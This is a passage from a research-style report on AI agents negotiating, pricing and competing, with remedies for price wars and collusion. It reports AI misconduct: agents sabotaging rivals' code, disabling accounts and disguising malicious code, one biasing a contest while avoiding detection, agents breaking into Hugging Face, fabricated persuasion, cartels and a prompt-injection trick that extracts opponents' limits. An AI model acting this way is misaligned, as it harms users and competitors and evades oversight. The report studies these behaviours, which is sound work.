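The slower side's opening offer therefore affects the price more. Here the price is a quarter of the seller's opening offer plus three quarters of the buyer's. If the seller had opened at 120, the price would have risen by only 5, to 60. If the buyer had opened at 20, the price would have dropped by 15, to 40.

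A seller that respects its limit would refuse 40. It would stop at 50 in round 4 and wait, while the buyer kept closing a tenth of the gap per round. After ten rounds they would still be almost 7 apart. If the program ended the talks there, they would be in deadlock, meaning the rounds ran out before anyone accepted or walked away. Both would lose a worthwhile deal, since the buyer was willing to pay 80.

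### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the value of a better negotiator in trades of real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received $100 and a Claude agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about items, prices and bargaining style. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. The agents agreed on 186 sales, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals the employees carried out.

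All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran three other markets in parallel. One also used only Opus, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12.

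The average employee took part in 5.4 deals in the real market. At a loss of roughly $2.50 per deal, a weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14 in a week, not counting the deals it failed to make.

One negotiation over a broken folding bike went much like the worked example, except that the two sides conceded equally. The buyer's agent revealed its $100 limit at the start. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38.

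Employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. But a seller who receives $38 has no obvious way to know that another agent would have got $65.

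Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained most of the difference. This fits the formula, in which a higher opening raises the price even if the seller concedes just as quickly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Their agents correctly inferred what the other side valued but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms.

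### Which side gives way

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronics and houses for up to 30 rounds. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6 per cent off the retail price. Against three weaker sellers, R1 got 11 to 17 per cent off, and its average payment fell by 7 to 14 per cent. The paper describes this as the seller earning up to 14 per cent less, but the figure measures revenue. Because the sellers' costs stayed the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. Weaker buyers facing R1 paid only 1 to 2 per cent extra.

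A more capable model isn't always a tougher negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts between a seller and a buyer, who had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's share of the joint profit averaged 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max, the strongest Qwen model in the study, was good at finding contracts with a high joint profit, but it kept only 27 per cent of that profit when it sold to the leading models from the other two companies.

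Stated patience had a larger effect on the split than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each would lose per round of delay. In Rubinstein's 1982 theory of alternating offers, which they use as a reference, the first proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless. With discount factors $\delta_1$ for the proposer and $\delta_2$ for the other side, the proposer keeps

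$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

of the gain, and the other side accepts at once. If both factors are 0.9, the proposer keeps 53 per cent. If the other side's is 0.4, the proposer keeps 94 per cent. A firm can therefore gain by giving its agent a patient prompt, whatever its own cost of waiting.

The agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicts for this market. At the stated discount factors, the delay eliminated about a third of the possible gains. But a round between language models takes seconds, so a real firm would lose far less, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

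### Giving away the limit

An agent that reveals its reservation price invites the other side to offer exactly that. In *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of models with human negotiators, people settled near $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's limit, whichever side they played, which left the seller with no gain. Several small models also disclosed their limits early when selling, although they were instructed not to.

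Some buyers in the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues made a similar mistake. When the seller asked, they disclosed a budget above the retail price, and then accepted an offer above retail. Large budgets also weakened bargaining in general, because buyers tended to accept once the price was within budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

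An opponent can also trick an agent into revealing its limit. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message contained a request for three offers, from opening to "best and final", and an assurance that Inject+Voss wouldn't see them. An agent can also bluff, as Opus 4.7 did with invented quotes in Vending-Bench.

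### Broken limits, loops and first offers

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) extended the design of Zhu, Sun and colleagues to 350 products and gave each agent one of six emotional states. The table compares failures across four experiments. Unless marked otherwise, ranges run from the best to the worst model or group of models.

| Experiment | Deal over the buyer's budget | Deal at a loss | No deal |
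|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | 0.4 to 11.8% | 0.3 to 7.9% (seller) | – |
| Luca and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.8% | 0.2 to 2.7% (seller) | 85% with neutral buyers, including 28% deadlocks |
| Liang and Xu | – | 0 to 19.2% (either side) | 1.1% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | – | – | about 32% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because some studies included negotiations where no good deal was possible. In half of Luca and colleagues' negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80 per cent of the seller's cost, so the right result was no deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues set the same budget in a fifth of theirs. Qwen-2.5 7B did worst on both of their measures, and sold below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of the cases with this impossible budget. It was also especially prone to deadlock as a buyer, because it kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a final one.

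Luca and colleagues report low rates of broken limits partly because their agents made few deals. By the paper's formula, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the budget in 1.8 per cent of all negotiations, but it reached a deal in only 9 per cent, so it exceeded the budget in about one in five of its deals.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the loss-making contracts came almost entirely from the three oldest models. For example, a buyer that expects to sell 40 units at 60 each, but agrees to pay 2,700 for 60 units, loses about 300. Both agents' prompts included the profit formula and an instruction to reject such contracts. The strongest model from each company never accepted any, and the middle group accepted them in 0.6 per cent of negotiations. A firm using a weak model could prevent these losses by having ordinary software check each contract before the agent accepts it.

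Some agents hardly haggle. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents contacted restaurants or contractors and paid for one of the proposals they received. Depending on the model and market, the agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 chose later proposals most often, but in the contractor market it still chose the first 60 per cent of the time and the third only 13 per cent.

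When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them.

### Do agents answer hostility in kind?

Angry buyers in Luca and colleagues' experiment reached a deal in 0.39 per cent of negotiations, compared with 15 per cent for neutral buyers and 29 per cent for happy ones. The angry buyers walked away from 87 per cent of their negotiations. Even if those included every negotiation where no deal was possible, they must also have walked away from at least 74 per cent of the negotiations where one was.

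Angry buyers agreed with angry sellers 0.03 per cent of the time and with happy sellers 0.02 per cent. The seller's anger made almost no difference, so the failures to agree don't seem to come from the two sides trading hostility. The researchers also fixed each agent's emotion in its prompt, so the experiment can't show whether one side's anger spreads to the other. The "anger" was mild, since the instruction was to respond firmly and resist discounts, although the label alone gave similar results.

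Sellers seemed to concede faster to angry buyers, cutting their price per round by about 13 per cent of the retail price, compared with 4.5 per cent for happy buyers. But talks with angry buyers were less than half as long. Multiplying the average cut by the average length suggests a total concession only about a quarter larger, and angry buyers usually refused the deal anyway.

Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also linked coldness to failed deals. They had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth from 0 to 100. They estimate by regression that when agents haggled over price alone, the chance of a deal rose from about 55 per cent for the coldest prompts to 73 per cent for the warmest. In negotiations over several issues, the warmest agents earned about 60 points less per completed deal, out of roughly 1,800, but about 260 more on average when failed talks were included. Part of this may reflect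 the quality of the prompts, since one of the coldest entries told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible.

Opponents usually responded to ruthlessness by leaving. MIT Sloan reports that one agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie, threaten and attack, and that other agents routinely walked away from it. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were also more likely to disengage from hostile content than to escalate. Hostility did not grow in the replies, although it often does among people on Reddit. Agents in Vending-Bench did threaten price wars, so they can be hostile, but in one-off haggling the easiest response is to leave.

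### Concession or spiral?

Most losses in these experiments come from one-sided concessions. Each cut in a price war gives the rival a reason to cut again, but a concession in haggling brings the sides closer to a deal that ends the exchange, and the other side gains what the conceding side loses. The exceptions are breakdowns, where both sides lose, and deals in which an agent breaks its own limit.

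Some small models move away from agreement as they haggle. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that made an offer and then countered with lower ones. If the seller responded by raising its price, the gap would widen with every reply, but the paper interprets the buyer's reversals as instability, not retaliation.

A price spiral could develop more easily across several deals than within one. Suppose the pair in the worked example trades every week, with the seller opening at last week's price and the buyer always opening at 40. The price then falls from 55 to 43.75 to 40.94 and continues towards 40, unless the seller refuses to sell below its reservation price. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters and recommend testing agents that remember earlier ones.

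Sellers could also compete on speed. If customers' agents take the first proposal, each business gains by replying slightly sooner than its rivals, who must then speed up too. Bansal and colleagues warn of such an arms race, though the businesses in their market could not adapt in this way. Customers would gain little from a reply that arrived a second earlier, and they could lose a good deal if businesses stopped competing on price and quality.

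## Does competition wear down honesty and restraint?

Businesses can also compete by exaggerating the merits of what they sell or by obstructing each other. Misleading claims, unlike price wars, hurt buyers as well as sellers, and they give no seller an advantage once every seller makes them.

Language model agents could get into such a race through training or through provocation. If a developer keeps training a model towards whatever wins customers, each version may be less honest than the last, and that change carries over into every later conversation. Provocation happens within a single run, when one agent's move leads another to do something worse. This does not change the model, so a fresh copy with the same instructions starts out as restrained as before.

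### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known evidence of drift comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

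El and Zou trained the models on these reactions by two methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the version that lost the vote and trains the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the twenty people said. Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives percentages, and a win rate of 50 means no improvement.

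| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Invented figures | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
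| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Invented figures | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Harmful content became more common on every measure except one, the invented figures in Llama's social media posts. The increase occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts in the article. El and Zou didn't test prompts without that instruction, so the instruction may still have limited the increase.

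The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Both pairs are mismatched, because the sales gain comes from fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback, while the vote gain is Llama's and the rise in disinformation is Qwen's. When the figures are matched, Llama's 6.3-point sales gain came with 5.7 per cent more misleading pitches, and its 4.9-point vote gain came with 26 per cent more invented figures. The social media figures are correctly paired, with Qwen gaining 7.5 points and producing 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

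### How much worse did the messages get?

Some of these increases are tiny. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same number of pitches from the trained Llama as from the untrained one. The change in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, because the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49.

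The measures are also narrower than their names. A post counted as "disinformation" if it gave any number that was missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the source said "at least 78". False statements without numbers did not count. The test for sales pitches was whether they recommended or excused unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether they were false. Populist language, such as "take back", can be honest.

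El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 messages per measure, and the two agreed on 16 to 18 of them. That agreement is reassuring for populism, which GPT-4o found in a quarter of the speeches, but less so for misleading pitches. When a check flags only 1 or 2 per cent of messages, a small rate of false alarms could account for most of the flags, and 20 messages are too few to rule that out.

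The measured deception also can't explain most of the added success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6 per cent of Llama's pitches as misleading. Even if the simulated customers had preferred every one of them to its rival, they would have added at most 1.3 points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, invented figures could explain at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain. Vaguer exaggeration may explain more. One trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", which is too vague to call false.

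In a test with real people, 38 participants compared Llama's pitches for 49 products and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), close to the simulated result. The training therefore made pitches more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. But at a deception rate of 2.6 per cent, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so this test can't show whether deception increases sales either.

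The simulated audience may have made deception too easy. Its members included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*, and they judged a product from the two pitches alone. Real customers can look up a claim, return the product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's reactions might therefore reduce the problem.

They also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. Win rates generally rose at least as much as before, but harmful content rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure, compared with 18 for the original audience. Misleading pitches and populist language still became more common. The average change in invented election figures was zero, and unsafe encouragement became slightly rarer.

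El and Zou also measured only the first step of a race to the bottom in honesty. They trained a model once and left its rival unchanged. If both sellers used the trained model, each would again win half the customers, who would now read slightly more misleading pitches. A seller would have to train again to get ahead, and the race would continue.

### Stronger training, more invention

Wei, Desai and colleagues (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026) found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning, which has a model generate many attempts and shifts it towards those that score best. Their model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its score was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Any evidence not on the list counted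 as fabricated, a firmer test than El and Zou's.

Before training, Qwen3-8B raised a sceptical juror's probability by 0.37 from a starting point of 0.1. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability by 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, and its fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gave false information in 73 per cent of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training against a sceptical one.

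The same models also fabricated more in tasks outside the training, when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better, as one would expect of drift.

A model that fabricates a claim is not always lying, since it may accept the claim as true, but the effect on the recipient is the same. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was true. The models accepted more of these claims as training went on, and more when asked in the role of prosecutor than outside it. So the training seems to have not only rewarded invention but also made the models worse at telling it from evidence.

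Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift:

- A prompt that defined permitted and forbidden tactics reduced forbidden ones by 6 to 14 per cent before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. In some cases the model's reasoning listed a tactic as forbidden and its argument used it anyway.
- Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, yet they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
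- Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half. Persuasion then improved by only about a quarter.

The penalty worked because it changed what the training rewarded, but it reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted claims. A firm using the penalty would also have to accept a less persuasive model, and its competitors might not do the same.

This experiment also had no rival, and the same model played the juror and graded the prosecutor's tactics. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) came closer to competition by training both sides of a negotiation. Its buyers and sellers, built on Qwen3-8B, haggled over groceries and other cheap goods, and the training rewarded only profit. GPT-5.2 scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest).

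Training the seller alone lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price ended above the most the buyer could afford to pay, so buyers lost money by trading. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, the seller's honesty fell again, fewer deals closed, and the combined gain fell by up to 14 per cent of the available surplus. In one condition, though, sellers gained 15 per cent of the surplus while buyers lost 22 per cent.

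The trained agents did most of the damage through their offers. They wrote the same bland pleasantries as before but named prices beyond the other side's limit, so an honesty check on the messages would have missed much of the harm.

Such training doesn't always clearly change behavior. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning for business success raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps and used different tasks, so the results don't directly conflict.

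### Does dishonesty win?

Training on success should favour dishonesty only where dishonesty helps agents succeed, and it doesn't always. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed with bids, and some prompts explicitly allowed deception. The stronger models that didn't use step-by-step reasoning deceived more when they had permission, scoring 0.62 instead of 0.36 on the paper's measure of deception. But they won only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the prompt didn't mention deception.

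Models that hadn't been trained on profit also gained little from misleading each other in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true. Despite this advantage, the better-informed agent usually got the worse deal. Opus 4.7 sellers that knew the buyer's limit kept only 28 per cent of the available gain.

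In the Old Bailey trials, by contrast, false information and logical argument were both associated with some of the largest changes in the juror's belief. A reward based only on that belief can't distinguish between the two, so training will strengthen whichever is easier for the model. I therefore expect the most drift away from honesty where customers can't check a claim until long after they have acted on it.

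All the models trained in these experiments were small. The closest evidence for a leading commercial model comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where Claude agents lied, formed cartels and broke truces. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed such conduct to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and left that training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors did, which suggests that the training accounted for part of the conduct. Anderson reports that the behaviours disappeared, but Andon Labs still found Opus 4.8 fixing prices and threatening rivals.

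### Three agents and one codebase

Agents can also lose restraint within hours, without any training. In an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model each had to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

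Only one version could be live at a time, so the agents undid each other's work just by following their instructions. All the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began protecting their own work and sabotaging everyone else's. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised malicious code, some of which could copy itself, as a rival's.

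Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- force, when one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, when all but one gave up and refused to escalate;
- truce, when all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way;
- no settlement within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), an article by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61 per cent of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60 per cent of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. The rest, about 40 per cent for each model if these second-hand figures are right, were truces, episodes of passivity and dozens of episodes that never settled.

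The mistake about motives helps explain why the conflict escalated. An agent that finds its work gone can treat the loss as an accident, a conflicting instruction or an attack. If it assumes an attack and locks its files, the next agent meets a real obstacle and has more reason to assume an attack too. After a few such moves, the agents really are hostile, although none of them intended to be. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it never forgave the other player for a single defection.

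In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realized that the others had different instructions. They left apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly.

The agents still had a conflict after they understood each other, because the backend could end up in only one language. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled this with a contest to see which version performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents conceded gracefully, but that meant abandoning what their own users had asked for because of a contest that no user had approved.

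### Why stronger models struck first

Mythos 5's 98 per cent measures only how its episodes ended. During episodes, Mythos-class models often locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. They were better at taking control of the server, so they could use force sooner. An agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

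Counting truces therefore overstates the restraint of these models, because sabotage before a truce still harms anyone relying on the server, even if an apology follows. One hour of sabotage is better than four, though, and episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Anthropic suspects that settling a conflict requires attention to what the other agents are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to show. It also requires a willingness to stop and defer to a person. Skill at the task doesn't guarantee either, and training an agent to overcome obstacles on its own may make it less willing to stop and defer. Anderson expects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents so eager to finish that small mistakes in their instructions lead to serious conflict.

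The experiment made conflict likely. The instructions were incompatible, every agent had enough access to shut out the others, and all three ran on the same model, so they were prone to the same misreading. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary instructions can lead to sabotage, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects.

Restraint can also erode within a run when agents are cooperating rather than competing. In July 2026, a group of cooperating OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' behavior may have been more an excuse than a motive.

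### A queue that nobody wins

Agents can also harm each other when none of them is hostile. When Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue described earlier, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

Each agent had a reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate, and the system accepts them at random. Each agent gets 10 per cent of the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets about 18 per cent, and the others drop to about 9 per cent each. Once all ten have doubled their rates, each is back at 10 per cent and the system has twice as many requests to handle.

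A simple model shows where this stops. Let $V$ be the total value of the places, $c$ the cost of one request and $n$ the number of agents, each of which receives a share of $V$ equal to its share of all requests. In equilibrium, the total number of requests is

$$R=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{V}{c}.$$

Together the agents spend $cR$, which is $(n-1)/n$ of the total value of the places, or 90 per cent with ten agents. Making requests cheaper doesn't reduce this total, because if the cost falls to a tenth, the agents send ten times as many. When requests cost an agent nothing, the only limit on how many it sends is how fast its program can run.

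Nobody collects what the agents waste, unlike in the dollar auction, and their requests may also slow the system for everyone. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have got through without the flood of requests, so the size of the loss is unknown.

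## What stops a price war without creating a cartel?

A price war ends when sellers stop undercutting each other, and the same restraint keeps high prices in place. A remedy that makes agents more restrained can therefore replace a price war with something close to a cartel, while one that makes them compete harder can replace collusion with a price war. Remedies should be judged by how far prices end up above or below the competitive level.

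Prices above the competitive level (1.47 in the standard market) hurt buyers at once, while prices below it hurt sellers first and buyers only later, if sellers go out of business.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated that later stage. Five firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each paid 1 per unit and 2 a day in overhead, and a firm that ran out of cash left the market permanently. When each buyer compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt. The survivor then had no competition, and the average price reached 3.42 times unit cost. With GPT-5.4, 67 per cent failed and the price reached 3.69 times unit cost. None of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms failed, and they charged 1.94 times unit cost.

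### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy is adding a sentence to the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers in the standard market to avoid collusion, but didn't explain how. The table shows average prices over five runs for each pair.

| Pair of sellers | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Patient and short-horizon | 2.00 | 1.05 |
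| One sees rival prices, one doesn't | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two short-horizon agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The patient sellers' price fell to 29 per cent below the competitive level, but stayed about 4 per cent above cost. By the logit formula, each seller's profit fell from about 24 per round to about 2, compared with 22 under competition, while the buyers' gain rose from about 11 to 113.

An instruction that only ended collusion would not push prices this low. A seller whose rival charges 1.04 would earn the most by charging about 1.33, which would more than triple its profit. Short-horizon pairs reached almost the same price without the instruction, so either cue may lead GPT-5-mini to price near cost, the textbook answer for identical goods. The pair with unequal data came closest to the competitive price, perhaps because a seller that can't see its rival's price can't match the rival's price cuts.

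DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted less strongly to a warning. Garra told its sellers that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. Under Prompt 1, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs still ended above the competitive level. Under Prompt 2, which mentions the benefits of undercutting, prices had been below that level without the warning, and the warning raised the average from 1.40 to 1.45.

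In *Institutional AI*, two firms choose quantities of two products, and one version of the prompt included a notice that banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. Across six pairings of models, with 90 runs with the notice and 90 without it, the notice reduced the share of runs with severe market division only from 50 to 44 per cent. But pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more when they had the notice, and their average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4.

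So the same model overreacted to one ban on collusion and ignored another. The wording, the market and the other instructions all differed, and no experiment has shown which difference mattered. Keppo and colleagues also point out that a firm may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that a regulator might be unable to verify it.

### An overseer that can refuse a price

An overseer can act on each price instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of overseer in a pricing duopoly. The first only logged decisions, the second asked for a single revision, and the third could veto a price.

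The best option depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark. Requests for revision were meant to correct high prices, but they pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below the benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three options.

Anto and Vazquez attribute these differences to how each model treated the overseer's limit in its notes. DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed, GPT-5.4 mini as a maximum to stay just under, and Claude as something it had discovered about the market.

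GPT-5.4 mini's response shows that any published price limit gives sellers an obvious price to settle on, even if they can't communicate. If an overseer in the standard market rejected every price above 1.60, two sellers could both charge 1.60 without discussing it. To avoid this, the overseer would have to set its limit close to the competitive price, which is much easier to calculate in a simulation than for a real shop.

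An overseer that monitors agents' messages can also miss the pressure influencing their prices. In the double auctions described earlier, having an overseer read the sellers' messages made almost no difference once management was demanding higher margins.

### Making high prices unprofitable

Garra also tested a penalty that grows with the size and duration of an overcharge, adapted from Harrington's 2005 model of cartels that face antitrust enforcement. The overcharge is the amount by which a seller's price exceeds the competitive price, multiplied by the units it sells. In every round, the program adds 15 per cent of the seller's overcharge to a running total, after reducing the previous total by 10 per cent. It then multiplies that total by a detection probability and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. After the first 24 rounds, when it is zero, the detection probability is

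$$\phi = 0.02+0.8\,\max(0,\bar z-0.2)+0.5\,\Delta z,$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\bar z$ is the market's average position over the last 25 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, and $\Delta z$ is any rise in that position since the previous round. The agents never see the formula, only their reduced profits.

If both sellers stay at the monopoly price, each one's running total settles at about 24.7 and the detection probability at 0.66. The penalty then takes about 16.3 of the 33.7 that each earns per round. That leaves 17.4, so a full cartel is less profitable than competing, which earns each seller 22.3.

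The penalty is much weaker at moderate prices. If both sellers charge 1.65, it takes only about 2 from each and leaves nearly 27, so two sellers who knew the formula could still gain by colluding at about that price. Garra's agents did not find this opportunity.

The table compares the penalty, the warning and a third remedy, which is to add another seller. It shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, with the gap from the competitive price in brackets.

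| Remedy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (+0.26) | 1.40 (−0.07) |
| Warning | 1.58 (+0.11) | 1.45 (−0.02) |
| Penalty | 1.51 (+0.04) | 1.43 (−0.04) |
| Extra seller | 1.33 (−0.06) | 1.29 (−0.10) |

The penalty kept prices within about 4 cents of the competitive level under both prompts, which makes it the most balanced of the three. But each average comes from only seven runs with one model, and Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts rather than comparing each remedy with no remedy.

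The penalty doesn't apply to prices that are too low, so it can't end a price war. It could also punish honest sellers if the regulator is wrong about the competitive price. Suppose unit cost rises from 1 to 1.30 and the regulator keeps using the old benchmark. The competitive price is now about 1.74, which counts as more than halfway to the monopoly price under the formula. The penalty would take nearly 30 per cent of the profit of two sellers who were competing normally.

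### A seller that doesn't join in

The extra seller was a simple program that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each round. It was not designed to undercut the agents, but it gave buyers another choice, which lowered the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39. Both agents then charged less than 1.39 on average in all 14 runs.

Garra's price-based collusion index exaggerates this undershoot, at −0.37 under Prompt 1 and −0.57 under Prompt 2. The monopoly price for the two agents is only 1.56 in this market, so a few cents change the index a lot. Under Prompt 1, the logit formula gives each agent a profit of about 12.4 per round, compared with 13.9 at the new competitive price.

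At these prices the extra seller would earn about 10 per round if its unit cost were also 1. A real business with low overhead might therefore be able to play this role without a subsidy. But regulators can't simply create such a business, and in a market with high overhead the lower profits might drive one of the original sellers out.

The extra seller was also the only remedy that clearly reduced how much the agents wrote about price wars, a kind of reasoning that earlier tests with GPT-4 had linked to higher prices. Garra reports a drop with all three remedies, from 1,610 sentences with no remedy to 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the extra seller. However, the first count appears to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. If so, an average run had 38 sentences with no remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the extra seller.

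### Fines for dividing a market

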